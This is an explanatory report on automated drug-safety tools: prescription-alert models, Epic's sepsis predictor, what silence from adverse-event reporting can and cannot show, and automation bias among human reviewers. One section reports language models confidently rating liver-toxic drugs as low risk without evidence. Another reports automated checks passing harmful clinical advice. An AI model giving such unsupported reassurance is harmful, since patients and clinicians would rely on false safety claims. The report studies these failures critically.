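The system ran on old records, so no doctor saw these alerts in time to act. The estimated savings of more than $60 per alert therefore depend on an assumption about how doctors would have responded. Medical Xpress' *Machine learning system makes more alerts for med errors* (2020) also reports that the study had industry funding and that some of its authors had industry ties.

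Sheba Medical Center in Israel tested MedAware on live orders. According to *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, the system checked 78,017 prescriptions and raised 282 alerts, a rate of 0.4 per cent. Doctors stopped or changed 135 of the flagged prescriptions (48 per cent), a high share given how often they override ordinary warnings.

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* adds that MedAware raised nearly 100 times fewer alerts than Sheba's older rule-based system and caused more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The second figure is presumably a rate per alert. If so, the older system still caused about 12 times as many changes in total, because it raised so many more alerts. MedAware would then be useful alongside the rules, but replacing them with it would be risky. Graafsma and colleagues list it as running on top of the regular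 software.

Researchers know little about what such systems miss. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors of unusual prescriptions often had a precision above 75 per cent, but that researchers had not systematically measured their recall. These detectors probably miss mistakes that many doctors make, because common mistakes don't look unusual. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found off-label use of newer blood thinners in 32 per cent of Asian patients with an irregular heartbeat. Off-label doses that are too low raise the risk of stroke without reducing major bleeding. A detector trained on these patients' records could easily learn to treat an inadequate dose as normal.

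### Hiding alerts that doctors would ignore

Other models leave the rules in place and predict which alerts a doctor will override, so that the hospital can hide those alerts. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* trained several models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a Taiwanese hospital. The best, a neural network, predicted physicians' responses very well. Graafsma and colleagues describe a much larger American project that used 3.5 million alerts. Their review includes ten studies of AI and medication alerts and covers work up to May 2023. Only two of the ten had put AI-based alerts into practice, and none had tested a model at an outside hospital.

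A model that accurately predicts which alerts doctors will override may still fail to identify which alerts are useless. Suppose a hospital trained a model on responses like those in Nanji's study, where doctors overrode 78 per cent of the kidney alerts. The model would learn that these, like the allergy alerts, were good candidates for hiding. Yet doctors wrongly dismissed 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A model that predicted their behaviour perfectly would hide all 69 and score 100 per cent on a test against the hospital's own log.

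Training a model on past overrides can teach it to hide alerts that mattered, most likely where doctors neglect a warning most consistently. The mistake would also be hard to discover later, because doctors can't respond to an alert they never see. Past responses can still be useful. If doctors override a warning because the patient has taken the combination safely for years, a model can learn to look for that history, which is a legitimate reason to hide the alert. But someone has to check the charts to know whether the model has learned that reason or only the doctors' habit of overriding the warning.

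A hospital could reduce the risk by training the model on reviewers' judgements, never letting it hide alerts about the most dangerous combinations, and continuing to show a random sample of the alerts it would hide. Each measure would also reduce the savings.

Jeong and colleagues took a safer approach to blood thinners at three Korean hospitals. They trained their model to predict when a pharmacist would need to intervene, rather than when a doctor would dismiss a warning. Their system also gives the maximum risk score to every prescription that breaks a rule, so the model can add alerts but can't hide any that the rules produce. This approach creates more alerts to review. The system flagged 19 per cent of prescriptions at the hospital that developed it and between 23 and 32 per cent elsewhere.

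Pharmacists considered 86 per cent of the alerts useful at the home hospital, but only 26 per cent at one outside hospital. At the home hospital, 12 of 88 alerts (14 per cent) needed an intervention, compared with apparently 82 of 310 (26 per cent) at the outside hospital. Pharmacists there seem to have called an alert useful only if it led to an intervention, whereas those at the home hospital also counted alerts that prompted a closer look. The system may therefore have worked better at the outside hospital than its usefulness score suggests.

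At least two pharmacists also checked every prescription in the validation, including those without alerts, and found no errors that the system had missed. This is much better evidence about recall than most studies provide, though the home hospital's test included only 12 errors. The training labels are less reliable, because routine pharmacist review found errors in only 1.1 per cent of the training prescriptions, compared with 2.6 per cent in the later check. The model therefore probably learned from many incorrect prescriptions that were labelled as correct.

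### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, which supplies record systems to many large American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly calculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before outside researchers had published a thorough test.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) provided one in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the alert threshold set at 6, the results were:

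| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

Recall was 33 per cent and precision 12 per cent, even though the model would have raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find one of these, and doctors would have been right to ignore most of the alerts.

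The number of alerts can also change without anyone altering the software. In 24 American hospitals, the model's daily alerts rose by 43 per cent in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the number of patients fell by 35 per cent. Many COVID-19 patients had fever and fast breathing, which also occur in sepsis.

A later Michigan study helps explain why a model can look better in one test than in another. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. Much of its apparent skill came from data that existed because doctors already suspected an infection,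 so alerts at that stage gave them little new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders and can be trained on each hospital's own patients. The changes address weaknesses in the first version, but they also mean the Michigan figures don't describe the new one, and a good result at one hospital is weak evidence that a differently trained copy will work well at another.

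Even the original model could help in some settings. In a randomised trial in an American emergency department, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied 598 patients the model had flagged. For about half of them, the system showed the warning to staff and notified a pharmacist. Those patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so the benefit may have depended on having someone whose job was to respond.

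## False reassurance: when silence is taken for safety

When a monitor raises no alert, people may conclude that a medicine is safe. That conclusion is justified only if the monitor would probably have detected harm if there were any. A weak study that finds no increase in risk can mislead people in the same way, and so can a language model that answers "low risk" without evidence.

### How often a harmful medicine produces no reports

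Suppose 100,000 people take a medicine that causes one extra case of liver failure for every 10,000 users, or 10 extra cases in all. If doctors report 6 per cent of cases, a typical rate in studies of under-reporting, the expected number of reports is 0.6. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no reports despite the harm is e⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55 per cent.

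An alert is less likely still, because many screening rules require at least three reports. The table keeps the excess risk at 1 in 10,000 and changes the other numbers:

| Users | Share of cases reported | Expected reports | Chance of no reports | Chance of fewer than three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 6% | 0.6 | 55% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 18% | 1.8 | 17% | 73% |
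| 500,000 | 6% | 3 | 5% | 42% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 6 | 0.2% | 6% |

Reports are also less likely when the harm takes time to develop. If the liver damage takes a year to develop and only 25,000 of the 100,000 users have taken the medicine that long, the expected number of reports falls to 0.15 and the chance of receiving none rises to 86 per cent.

The same calculation can be run backwards to find the largest excess risk that is still compatible with no reports. Setting the chance of silence at 5 per cent gives:

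Largest compatible risk ≈ 3 ÷ (users × share of cases reported)

If a drug has 100,000 users, 6 per cent of cases of a side effect are reported, and no reports arrive, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the side effect's rate at 1 in 2,000. The absence of reports is therefore no stronger evidence of safety than a trial of 6,000 people in which doctors would have caught every case and found none.

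The weak point is that nobody knows the reporting rate for a harm nobody has noticed. The rate is probably lower than average, since doctors mostly report what they suspect. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends that assessors repeat their calculations with the number of observed cases multiplied by up to 10, to allow for under-reporting. This helps when there are a few cases, but it makes no difference when there are none.

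*Computing limits on medicine risks based on collections of individual case reports* (Caster, Norén and Edwards, 2014) gives narcolepsy figures for 688,566 people aged 4 to 19 in Finland who received the swine flu vaccine Pandemrix. By 15 August 2010, the Finnish authorities had received only one report of narcolepsy in this group. An epidemiological study with the same end date found 46 cases, so about 2 per cent had been reported.

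Caster and colleagues use such reports to estimate a range for the true risk. Dividing the narcolepsy reports by the number of people vaccinated gives a lower limit of 1 in 688,566. Dividing them by all 177 Finnish reports about the vaccine in that age group gives an upper limit of 1 in 177. The rate in the epidemiological study, about 1 in 15,000, falls between the two. But the upper limit assumes that people report narcolepsy at least as readily as other events after the vaccine, which may not be true before anyone suspects a link. With no narcolepsy reports, the formula would give an upper limit of zero, so it can't be used to infer safety from a lack of reports.

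### Dabigatran and the bleeding reports

The reassurance about dabigatran came from a study of insurance claims, despite many case reports of bleeding. FDA approved the drug, sold as Pradaxa, in October 2010 to prevent strokes in people with atrial fibrillation. The main alternative was warfarin, and both drugs can cause serious bleeding because they stop blood from clotting. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, by three FDA officials (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013), describes an unusually high rate of bleeding reports for dabigatran, higher than warfarin's in the same period. *Dabigatran, bleeding, and the regulators* (Moore, Cohen and Mattison, 2014) says the manufacturer had counted 9,049 bleeding events worldwide by December 2011, including 368 deaths.

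FDA's *Safety review of post-market reports of serious bleeding events* (2011) gave a good reason not to compare these counts directly. Doctors had known for over 50 years that warfarin causes bleeding, so they seldom reported it. If they reported 1 per cent of bleeds on warfarin and 10 per cent of those on dabigatran, dabigatran would have ten times as many reports per user even if the two drugs caused bleeding at the same rate.

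The agency used Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version of its Sentinel system, to compare people who had started warfarin or dabigatran between October 2010 and December 2011. Rates of gut bleeding were 1.6 to 2.2 times higher on warfarin than on dabigatran, and rates of brain bleeding were 2.1 to 3.0 times higher. FDA's *Update on the risk for serious bleeding events with the anticoagulant Pradaxa* (2012) concluded that bleeding rates "do not appear to be higher" with dabigatran. It also warned that the analysis did not adjust for age or other illnesses, and that nobody had checked the diagnosis codes against medical records.

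Headlines soon omitted those warnings. Healio (2012) ran "Pradaxa not linked to excess bleeding risk", and the manufacturer titled its press release *FDA Mini-Sentinel Assessment Reinforces Safety Data of Pradaxa* (2012). In March 2013 the FDA officials called the surge "a salient example of stimulated reporting", as Husten (2013) reports in *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran*. They acknowledged the lack of adjustment and, according to MM+M (2013), said that two more careful studies were under way.

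Critics pointed out that better evidence already existed. According to the NHS's summary, *A Comparison of Results of the US Food and Drug Administration's Mini-Sentinel* pooled the randomised trials and found that dabigatran raised the risk of gut bleeding by 41 per cent. In Mini-Sentinel, dabigatran users had 1.6 gut bleeds per 100,000 days and warfarin users had 3.5. Ilke Sipahi, the cardiologist who led the comparison, told MedicalResearch.com that it was surprising to see the FDA pay more attention to claims data than to large trials.

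Moore and colleagues add that the Mini-Sentinel result rested on only 19 gut bleeds among dabigatran users. Chance is unlikely to explain the result, because even the upper 95 per cent limit for a count of 19, about 30, would give a rate of only 2.5 per 100,000 days. A difference between the patients is more plausible. *Controlling Confounding in a Study of Oral Anticoagulants* found in another group that people starting dabigatran tended to be younger than those starting warfarin, and to have fewer kidney problems and less previous bleeding in the upper gut.

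FDA then compared more than 134,000 Medicare patients, matched on age, illnesses and other medicines. FDA (2014) reported more gut bleeding with dabigatran and much less bleeding in the brain. *Dabigatran Versus Warfarin for Atrial Fibrillation in Real-World Clinical Practice* pooled seven observational studies and found the same pattern, with a larger excess of gut bleeding in older populations. A matched Sentinel study of 25,289 pairs of patients, *Outcomes of Dabigatran and Warfarin for Atrial Fibrillation in Contemporary Practice* (2017), found no clear difference in bleeding outside the brain overall, but higher rates of gut bleeding with dabigatran in older patients and those with kidney disease. In the table, a ratio above 1 means more bleeding with dabigatran:

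| Evidence | Gut bleeding | Bleeding in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials, pooled | 1.41 | – |
| Mini-Sentinel, unadjusted | 0.45–0.63 | 0.33–0.48 |
| Medicare, matched | 1.28 | 0.34 |
| Seven observational studies, pooled | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| Sentinel, matched | 0.89 (all bleeding outside the brain) | 0.51 |

Unlike some other studies, *Risk of Gastrointestinal Bleeding Among Dabigatran Users*, a self-controlled study of people with commercial insurance, found no excess of gut bleeding. These patients were probably younger on average than those on Medicare, which would fit the pattern of higher risk in old age.

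FDA's reassurance was correct about bleeding in the brain and about major bleeding overall, which was about equally common with the two drugs in the Medicare study. For every 1,000 patients treated for a year, dabigatran was associated with about eight more major gut bleeds, but six fewer brain bleeds and five fewer deaths. FDA was also right that report counts exaggerated the difference between the drugs. It was wrong about gut bleeding in older people, who take these drugs most. In 2012 it had called the Mini-Sentinel result consistent with the main trial, and in 2014 it said the same of the Medicare study's gut bleeding result, which was the opposite.

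Moore and colleagues also argue that the comparison with warfarin failed to address how many of the bleeds were avoidable. Blood levels of dabigatran varied at least 5.5-fold between patients on the same dose. European regulators had approved a lower dose for older patients, but FDA had refused to. The European agency examined reported deaths from bleeding and found that 23 per cent were in patients who had taken the higher dose but would have received the lower one under its guidelines. Two of the three authors had worked as expert consultants in lawsuits against drug companies, but their point is strong, because a drug can be no worse than its rival and still cause bleeding that a better dose would prevent.

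Taking the raw reports at face value could also have done harm. MDedge's *Rivaroxaban linked to more bleeding compared with dabigatran in elderly patients* reports that a later FDA-led study of about 119,000 Medicare patients found substantially more bleeding with rivaroxaban, a competing drug, than with dabigatran. American doctors were prescribing rivaroxaban two to three times as often as dabigatran. According to MDedge, the researchers suggested that the large number of reports about dabigatran may have been part of the reason.

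### Five language models and liver injury

A language model can produce false reassurance much faster than an agency, because it will usually answer a question about any drug. *Confident but unsupported* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how five models handled questions about liver injury when given no evidence. The audit covered 47 drugs, 22 of them long established and 25 recent or little known. Each model assessed every drug three times in each of two conditions, giving 1,410 responses.

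In the closed-book condition, the models got only the drug's name and had to answer from memory. In the other condition, they had to answer using only a packet of titles and abstracts from PubMed, a medical research database. Software had already sorted these records and counted how many contained direct evidence about the drug and liver injury. If the count was zero, the model had instructions to abstain from a verdict or answer "uncertain", and not to treat missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

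The packets contained no direct evidence for 38 drugs and some for the other nine:

| Model | Abstained from memory, 38 drugs | Abstained under the rule, 38 drugs | Gave a definite risk level when given evidence, 9 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.3% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1% | 100% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
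| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.3% | 100% | 25.9% |

When answering from memory, every model confidently rated as "low risk" some drugs that reference lists class as harmful to the liver. With the packets and the rule, four models never did this and Qwen did it once. DeepSeek and Qwen had also given seven "high risk" answers from memory about drugs chosen as harmless controls, but under the rule no model gave any.

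The 100 per cent figures measure how reliably the models followed an instruction. The software decided whether evidence was missing, and the models responded as the prompt specified. A one-line program that printed "cannot assess" whenever the count was zero would have scored as well. Shi and colleagues state that the result does not show that the models recognised the gap themselves.

A follow-up test with DeepSeek and Qwen addressed that question more directly. When the models received the abstracts without the software's labels, both abstained far more often than when they answered from memory. This suggests that they could partly tell when the abstracts were irrelevant, though the test was small. Warning the models more strongly about uncertainty also increased abstention, but they still gave low-risk answers about drugs on the harmful list.

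The closed-book figures also need some care. A model answering from memory, without seeing the packet, may have learned about the drug from product labels and textbooks, which the packet left out. Its answer could be correct even if nothing in the packet supported it.

Two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers that models had given from memory. One found all 24 ratings reasonable and did not object to the reassurance in any of them. The second found 22 ratings reasonable and objected to three answers. One of these gave aliskiren, a blood pressure medicine, a risk score of zero with high confidence, which was too absolute even though "low" was a fair category. The other two rated the anaesthetic bupivacaine as low risk despite rare reports of liver injury. The sample was too small and selective to give an error rate, but it shows that a model that disagrees with a reference list is not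 always wrong. The list used here classed metformin and the hay fever medicine cetirizine as harmful, though they very rarely injure the liver.

Both experts agreed with all 15 of the models' abstentions that they reviewed. But whether an abstention is well founded also depends on the search behind it, and when Shi and colleagues searched PubMed titles and abstracts again, they found direct evidence for five more drugs. The packets had therefore covered only nine of the 14 drugs (64 per cent) for which this kind of search could find direct evidence, and 13 of 31 relevant records. Four of the five missed drugs were on the list of harmful ones.

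The models had abstained on those five drugs as well, as the rule required. If the search had failed and returned nothing for any drug, they would presumably have abstained on all 47 and still scored 100 per cent. Abstaining is safer than answering "low risk", but a reader who sees "no direct evidence" could easily take it to mean that researchers have looked and found nothing.

### What a "no signal" statement should contain

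A statement that a monitor has found no signal should give readers enough information to work out what harms the monitor could have detected. They need to know how many people took the medicine and what share of cases would have been reported. They also need the number of users broken down by length of treatment, because someone who started last week can't yet have had a reaction that takes a year to develop.

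With those numbers, the agency or company can state the smallest risk it would probably have detected. If the reporting rate is uncertain, it should do so for more than one plausible rate. If it acts only on three or more reports, the 3 in the formula becomes about 6.3. With 100,000 users and a 6 per cent reporting rate, silence is then compatible with an excess risk as high as about 1 in 950.

The statement must also describe gaps in the data, such as patients the system doesn't cover and harms it doesn't record. Sometimes the number of users is missing too. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes it as generally unknown in databases of case reports. Without that number, nobody can calculate a smallest detectable risk, and the statement should include that fact. Finally, the statement needs a date, because new evidence can soon make it outdated. Sweden announced its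 investigation of Pandemrix within days of the Finnish count of one narcolepsy report.

For the invented liver example, an honest statement might read:

> By 30 June, about 100,000 people had taken this medicine, 25,000 of them for at least a year. We had received no reports of liver failure. If doctors report 6 per cent of cases, an excess risk above 1 in 2,000 is unlikely. If they report 2 per cent, we can rule out only risks above about 1 in 670. For damage that takes a year to develop, the same reporting rates give limits of 1 in 500 and about 1 in 170. We have not searched hospital records, and we know little about patients who already had liver disease.

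This formula would not have worked for dabigatran, because bleeding is common and there were plenty of reports. A study that compares two drugs should give the number of events, the range of risks consistent with the data and the likely direction of any bias. FDA's 2012 announcement gave the dates and acknowledged that the analysis was unadjusted, but the number of bleeds did not appear until the following March. The announcement should also have said that the trials had found more gut bleeding with dabigatran.

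A language model that abstains should give similar details. From "insufficient evidence" alone, the reader can't tell whether the software searched thoroughly or barely at all. A better answer would name the sources and search date, say that the search did not cover product labels or full articles, and give the share of known evidence the same search found in its most recent test.

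## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Most automated tools in drug safety rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Controlled experiments, nearly all from outside drug safety, have found that people often overlook rare errors and accept wrong advice from software that is usually right.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

CIOMS borrows three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision. The drug company's translation assistant works this way, because a human translator checks every translation. A human on the loop helps to design the system and then monitors it without reviewing each output. Staff at the regulator with the automated duplicate detector have this role, since they can't check every report. A human in command decides whether to use a system at all, and for what. A head of drug safety exercises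 this control by letting a language model fill in case forms but not judge causes.

CIOMS suggests that people check a large share of a new tool's output at first and check less as it proves reliable. If software that picks out serious cases starts to miss some, staff might go back to reading every case it classed as non-serious until they understand the fault. CIOMS expects an organisation to provide a risk assessment to justify any major process that has no human in or on the loop. It also concedes that human review does not guarantee accurate output.

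### Why people miss rare errors

CIOMS warns that people are more likely to miss very rare errors than frequent ones, so an accurate system may need special monitoring. Psychologists call this the low prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search.

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. In 2008 Rich and colleagues found that people also missed rare targets more often in a difficult search for letters and in an easy search for a horizontal line among vertical ones, so the effect isn't limited to targets that are hard to see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same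 effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

Suppose the same miss rates applied to staff checking 10,000 computer-generated records. If half of the records contained an error, staff would miss 350 of the 5,000 errors. If better software cut the error rate to 1 per cent, they would miss 30 of the 100. The better software is still much safer, but undetected errors fall only about 12-fold while total errors fall 50-fold.

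These exact miss rates probably don't apply to case reports, because comparing a record with its source is a different task from finding an object in a picture. But the range of error rates is realistic. In the GPT-4 pilot that CIOMS describes, about 3.5 per cent of data points needed correction, and the worst errors, such as invented medicines, were presumably much rarer.

People may miss rare targets more often because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, or because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tracked mind wandering in 60 people and concluded that it was the main cause of these misses (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

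Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier remedies that failed: forcing people to wait before answering, splitting each image into two parts, and using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not yet looked at.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

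In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8 to 20.

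That average includes the three patients for whom both groups had sound advice, so the loss on the other three was probably closer to 28 points. Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent did. Every physician in the trial had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better without it.

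An experiment with pharmacists did include that comparison. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images. Each pharmacist checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice, which was wrong for 18 of them. Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pills matched on features such as colour and shape. The others also saw a chart of how certain the model was. The table gives the share of correct decisions:

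| Bottle contains | AI advice | No AI | AI without certainty | AI with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medicine | Reject (right) | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong medicine | Accept (wrong) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right medicine | Accept (right) | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right medicine | Reject (wrong) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the model's certainty helped protect pharmacists from advice to accept the wrong medicine. The evidence for this is very weak, because each pharmacist saw only two bottles with that advice. The accuracy rates of 83.3 and 76.7 per cent represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. There is much stronger evidence that wrong advice to reject a correct bottle did harm, since it comes from 240 decisions in each group.

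Overall, the pharmacists were still slightly more accurate with AI than without it, at 93 to 94 per cent compared with 91 per cent. For correctly filled bottles, advice without the certainty chart raised accuracy by 4.6 points when it was right and lowered it by 13.4 when it was wrong, so it had to be right more than about three-quarters of the time to help. The real model was more than 98 per cent accurate, but the team lowered its accuracy so that pharmacists would see enough errors. Without that change, wrong advice would be much less common, but pharmacists would probably also trust the model more.

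In the experiment, 24 per cent of bottles were misfilled, far more than in pharmacies, where Lester and colleagues put dispensing errors at 1.5 per cent. Pharmacists working alone still missed 19 per cent of the misfilled bottles in the experiment. The low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, suggests that pharmacists would miss a larger share in practice.

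### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experience helps, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. They believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

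| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. This matters for drug safety because junior staff may do the first review, as in the MARCA test of causality software.

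People can also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found that in 16 per cent of cases, doctors looking for disease in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Training that only teaches people to distrust software could make this worse.

Real consultations provide some evidence against automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's assessment of the patient. Researchers could barely distinguish these doctors' notes from those of doctors without it, so the doctors were probably not copying its conclusions wholesale. But nobody planted errors in the assessments, so the trial does not show how doctors would have handled wrong ones.

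### Pharmacists with a language model

The most encouraging result comes from a Singapore study, *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 40 fictional patient cases from 16 medical and surgical specialties and put 91 prescribing errors into them. A panel of experienced pharmacists and physicians decided in advance what counted as an error and how much harm it could do. Six pharmacists then reviewed one set of seven or eight cases with a language model's notes and another set without them, in random order and at least a day apart. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done best of five in earlier testing and is now several generations old.

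Pharmacists using the model correctly identified 61 per cent of the errors, compared with 46 per cent for pharmacists alone and 52 per cent for the model alone. For the 29 errors that could cause serious harm, pharmacists using the model identified 66 per cent, which Ong and colleagues describe as 1.5 times the rate for pharmacists alone.

The 1.5-fold figure is uncertain because there were only 29 serious errors, so it amounts to a difference of roughly six. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between pharmacists, the model and the two together (p = 0.38). The pharmacists also knew when they were using the model, as they would in practice.

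Pharmacists working alone identified 52 per cent of inappropriate doses or schedules, a common type of error, but only 43 per cent when they had the model's notes. Ong and colleagues point out that the model had no special training on current dosing guidelines, and compare the result with earlier findings that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. An assistant can therefore improve people's average performance while making them worse at the tasks where it is weak.

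The study also does not show how the pair would perform when errors are rare, because each case contained more than two errors on average. The team adapted the errors from records of mistakes that pharmacists had already caught, so the study did not test the kinds they usually miss.

### Adding an independent second reader

Readers tend to miss the same errors, so adding a second reader helps less than it would if their misses were independent. If two readers each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, only 9 per cent get past both. Now suppose that 20 of every 100 errors are too well hidden for anyone to notice, and that each reader misses ten of the other 80 at random. Each reader still misses 30 in total, but about 21 get past both.

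Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the low prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, and another in which it did not. They also note that paying two people to do every search may be too expensive.

Software can act as a second reader for human reviewers. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-month trial in which FDA safety reviewers could use software that finds duplicate reports in their own work. Several reviewers kept their usual method and used the tool as a backup. One said it had saved no time but had identified duplicates "I would have missed". Others saved time, and most reviewers said they were likely to use it.

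Reviewers are at less risk of automation bias if they do their own search for duplicate reports before they look at the tool's results. Having a person check the tool's suggestions also works well for duplicates because a suspected match is quick to confirm. The developers built the tool to use many of the same clues as the reviewers and to display them on screen. But the evidence for the tool's value comes from the reviewers' own accounts, so it doesn't show how many more duplicates they found with it.

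A second reader is harder to use for judging causality. In an earlier FDA study, three reviewers separated reports where the medicine was at least a possible cause from those where it was an unlikely cause or it was impossible to tell. All three agreed on 61 per cent of the reports. On the other 39 per cent, one reviewer disagreed with the other two, so a randomly chosen pair would disagree on 26 per cent of all reports. A department that used two readers would need a third opinion on about a quarter of its cases.

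### Planting test cases

Airports in many countries insert fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tell screeners when they spot one. A drug safety department could similarly plant records with known errors.

Becker and colleagues tested the idea on 102 students who searched for a T among shapes resembling an L. The T appeared in 10 per cent of 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven experiments. In those, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

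The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved more on the letter that appeared more often in the planted trials. In a safety department, planting invented medicine names might make reviewers better at noticing invented names but not wrong dates. The department would have to plant all the kinds of error that matter, but it can't plant kinds that nobody there has thought of.

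The number of planted cases needed could also be a problem. Becker and colleagues think planted cases work by making targets seem more common, and theirs raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent in a batch of 1,000 records with ten real errors, a department would have to add 320 records with planted errors and keep them all out of the safety database.

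A smaller number of planted errors would still be useful for measurement. If a reviewer finds 35 of 50, the department can estimate that person's recall for errors of that kind, which it can't do with real records whose errors are unknown.

### Reading a sample of what the software passed

*When Silence Signals Safety*, a 2026 editorial, warns that software that screens prescriptions can give false reassurance. Reviewers can directly test whether staff can rely on the software by reading a random sample of the prescriptions that raised no alert.

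In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) ran a language model's clinical advice through five automatic safety checks, which blocked an answer or referred it to a clinician if it broke a rule. By the automated score, none of the answers that users would have received broke a rule. An emergency physician then read 30 of the answers that had passed and judged five potentially harmful, two of them catastrophically so. All five contained mistakes in clinical reasoning, such as a misread lab result, which the checks were not designed to catch.

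One physician reviewed only 30 answers, so the true share of harmful answers could be anywhere from 7 to 34 per cent. But the review still revealed a kind of failure that the automated score could not detect.

Sampling is much less informative when errors are rare. By the rule of three, if a reader finds no errors in 300 records, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent. If the reader would miss 30 per cent of errors, that limit rises to about 1.4 per cent. Sampling can show that a tool has a serious problem, but a department would need thousands of records to rule out a rare one. CIOMS sensibly advises concentrating samples on whatever has changed after a software update.

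### Sending uncertain cases to people

Software can also refer difficult cases to a specialist. This saves work and may reduce the low prevalence effect. Suppose 1,000 records contain ten errors, and the software refers 100 records that include eight of them. Errors then make up 8 per cent of the records the specialist reads, instead of 1 per cent. The other two errors are among the 900 records that nobody reads, so the department still has to sample those.

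The number of referrals depends heavily on the model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, more than 99 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers went straight to the user, but fewer than half of those from a small model, Qwen 7B, did. A department that chose the smaller model to save money could end up spending the savings on reviewers' time, and too many referrals could cause the same alert fatigue that hospital warnings do. The five harmful answers also show that referral fails when the software doesn't detect a mistake.

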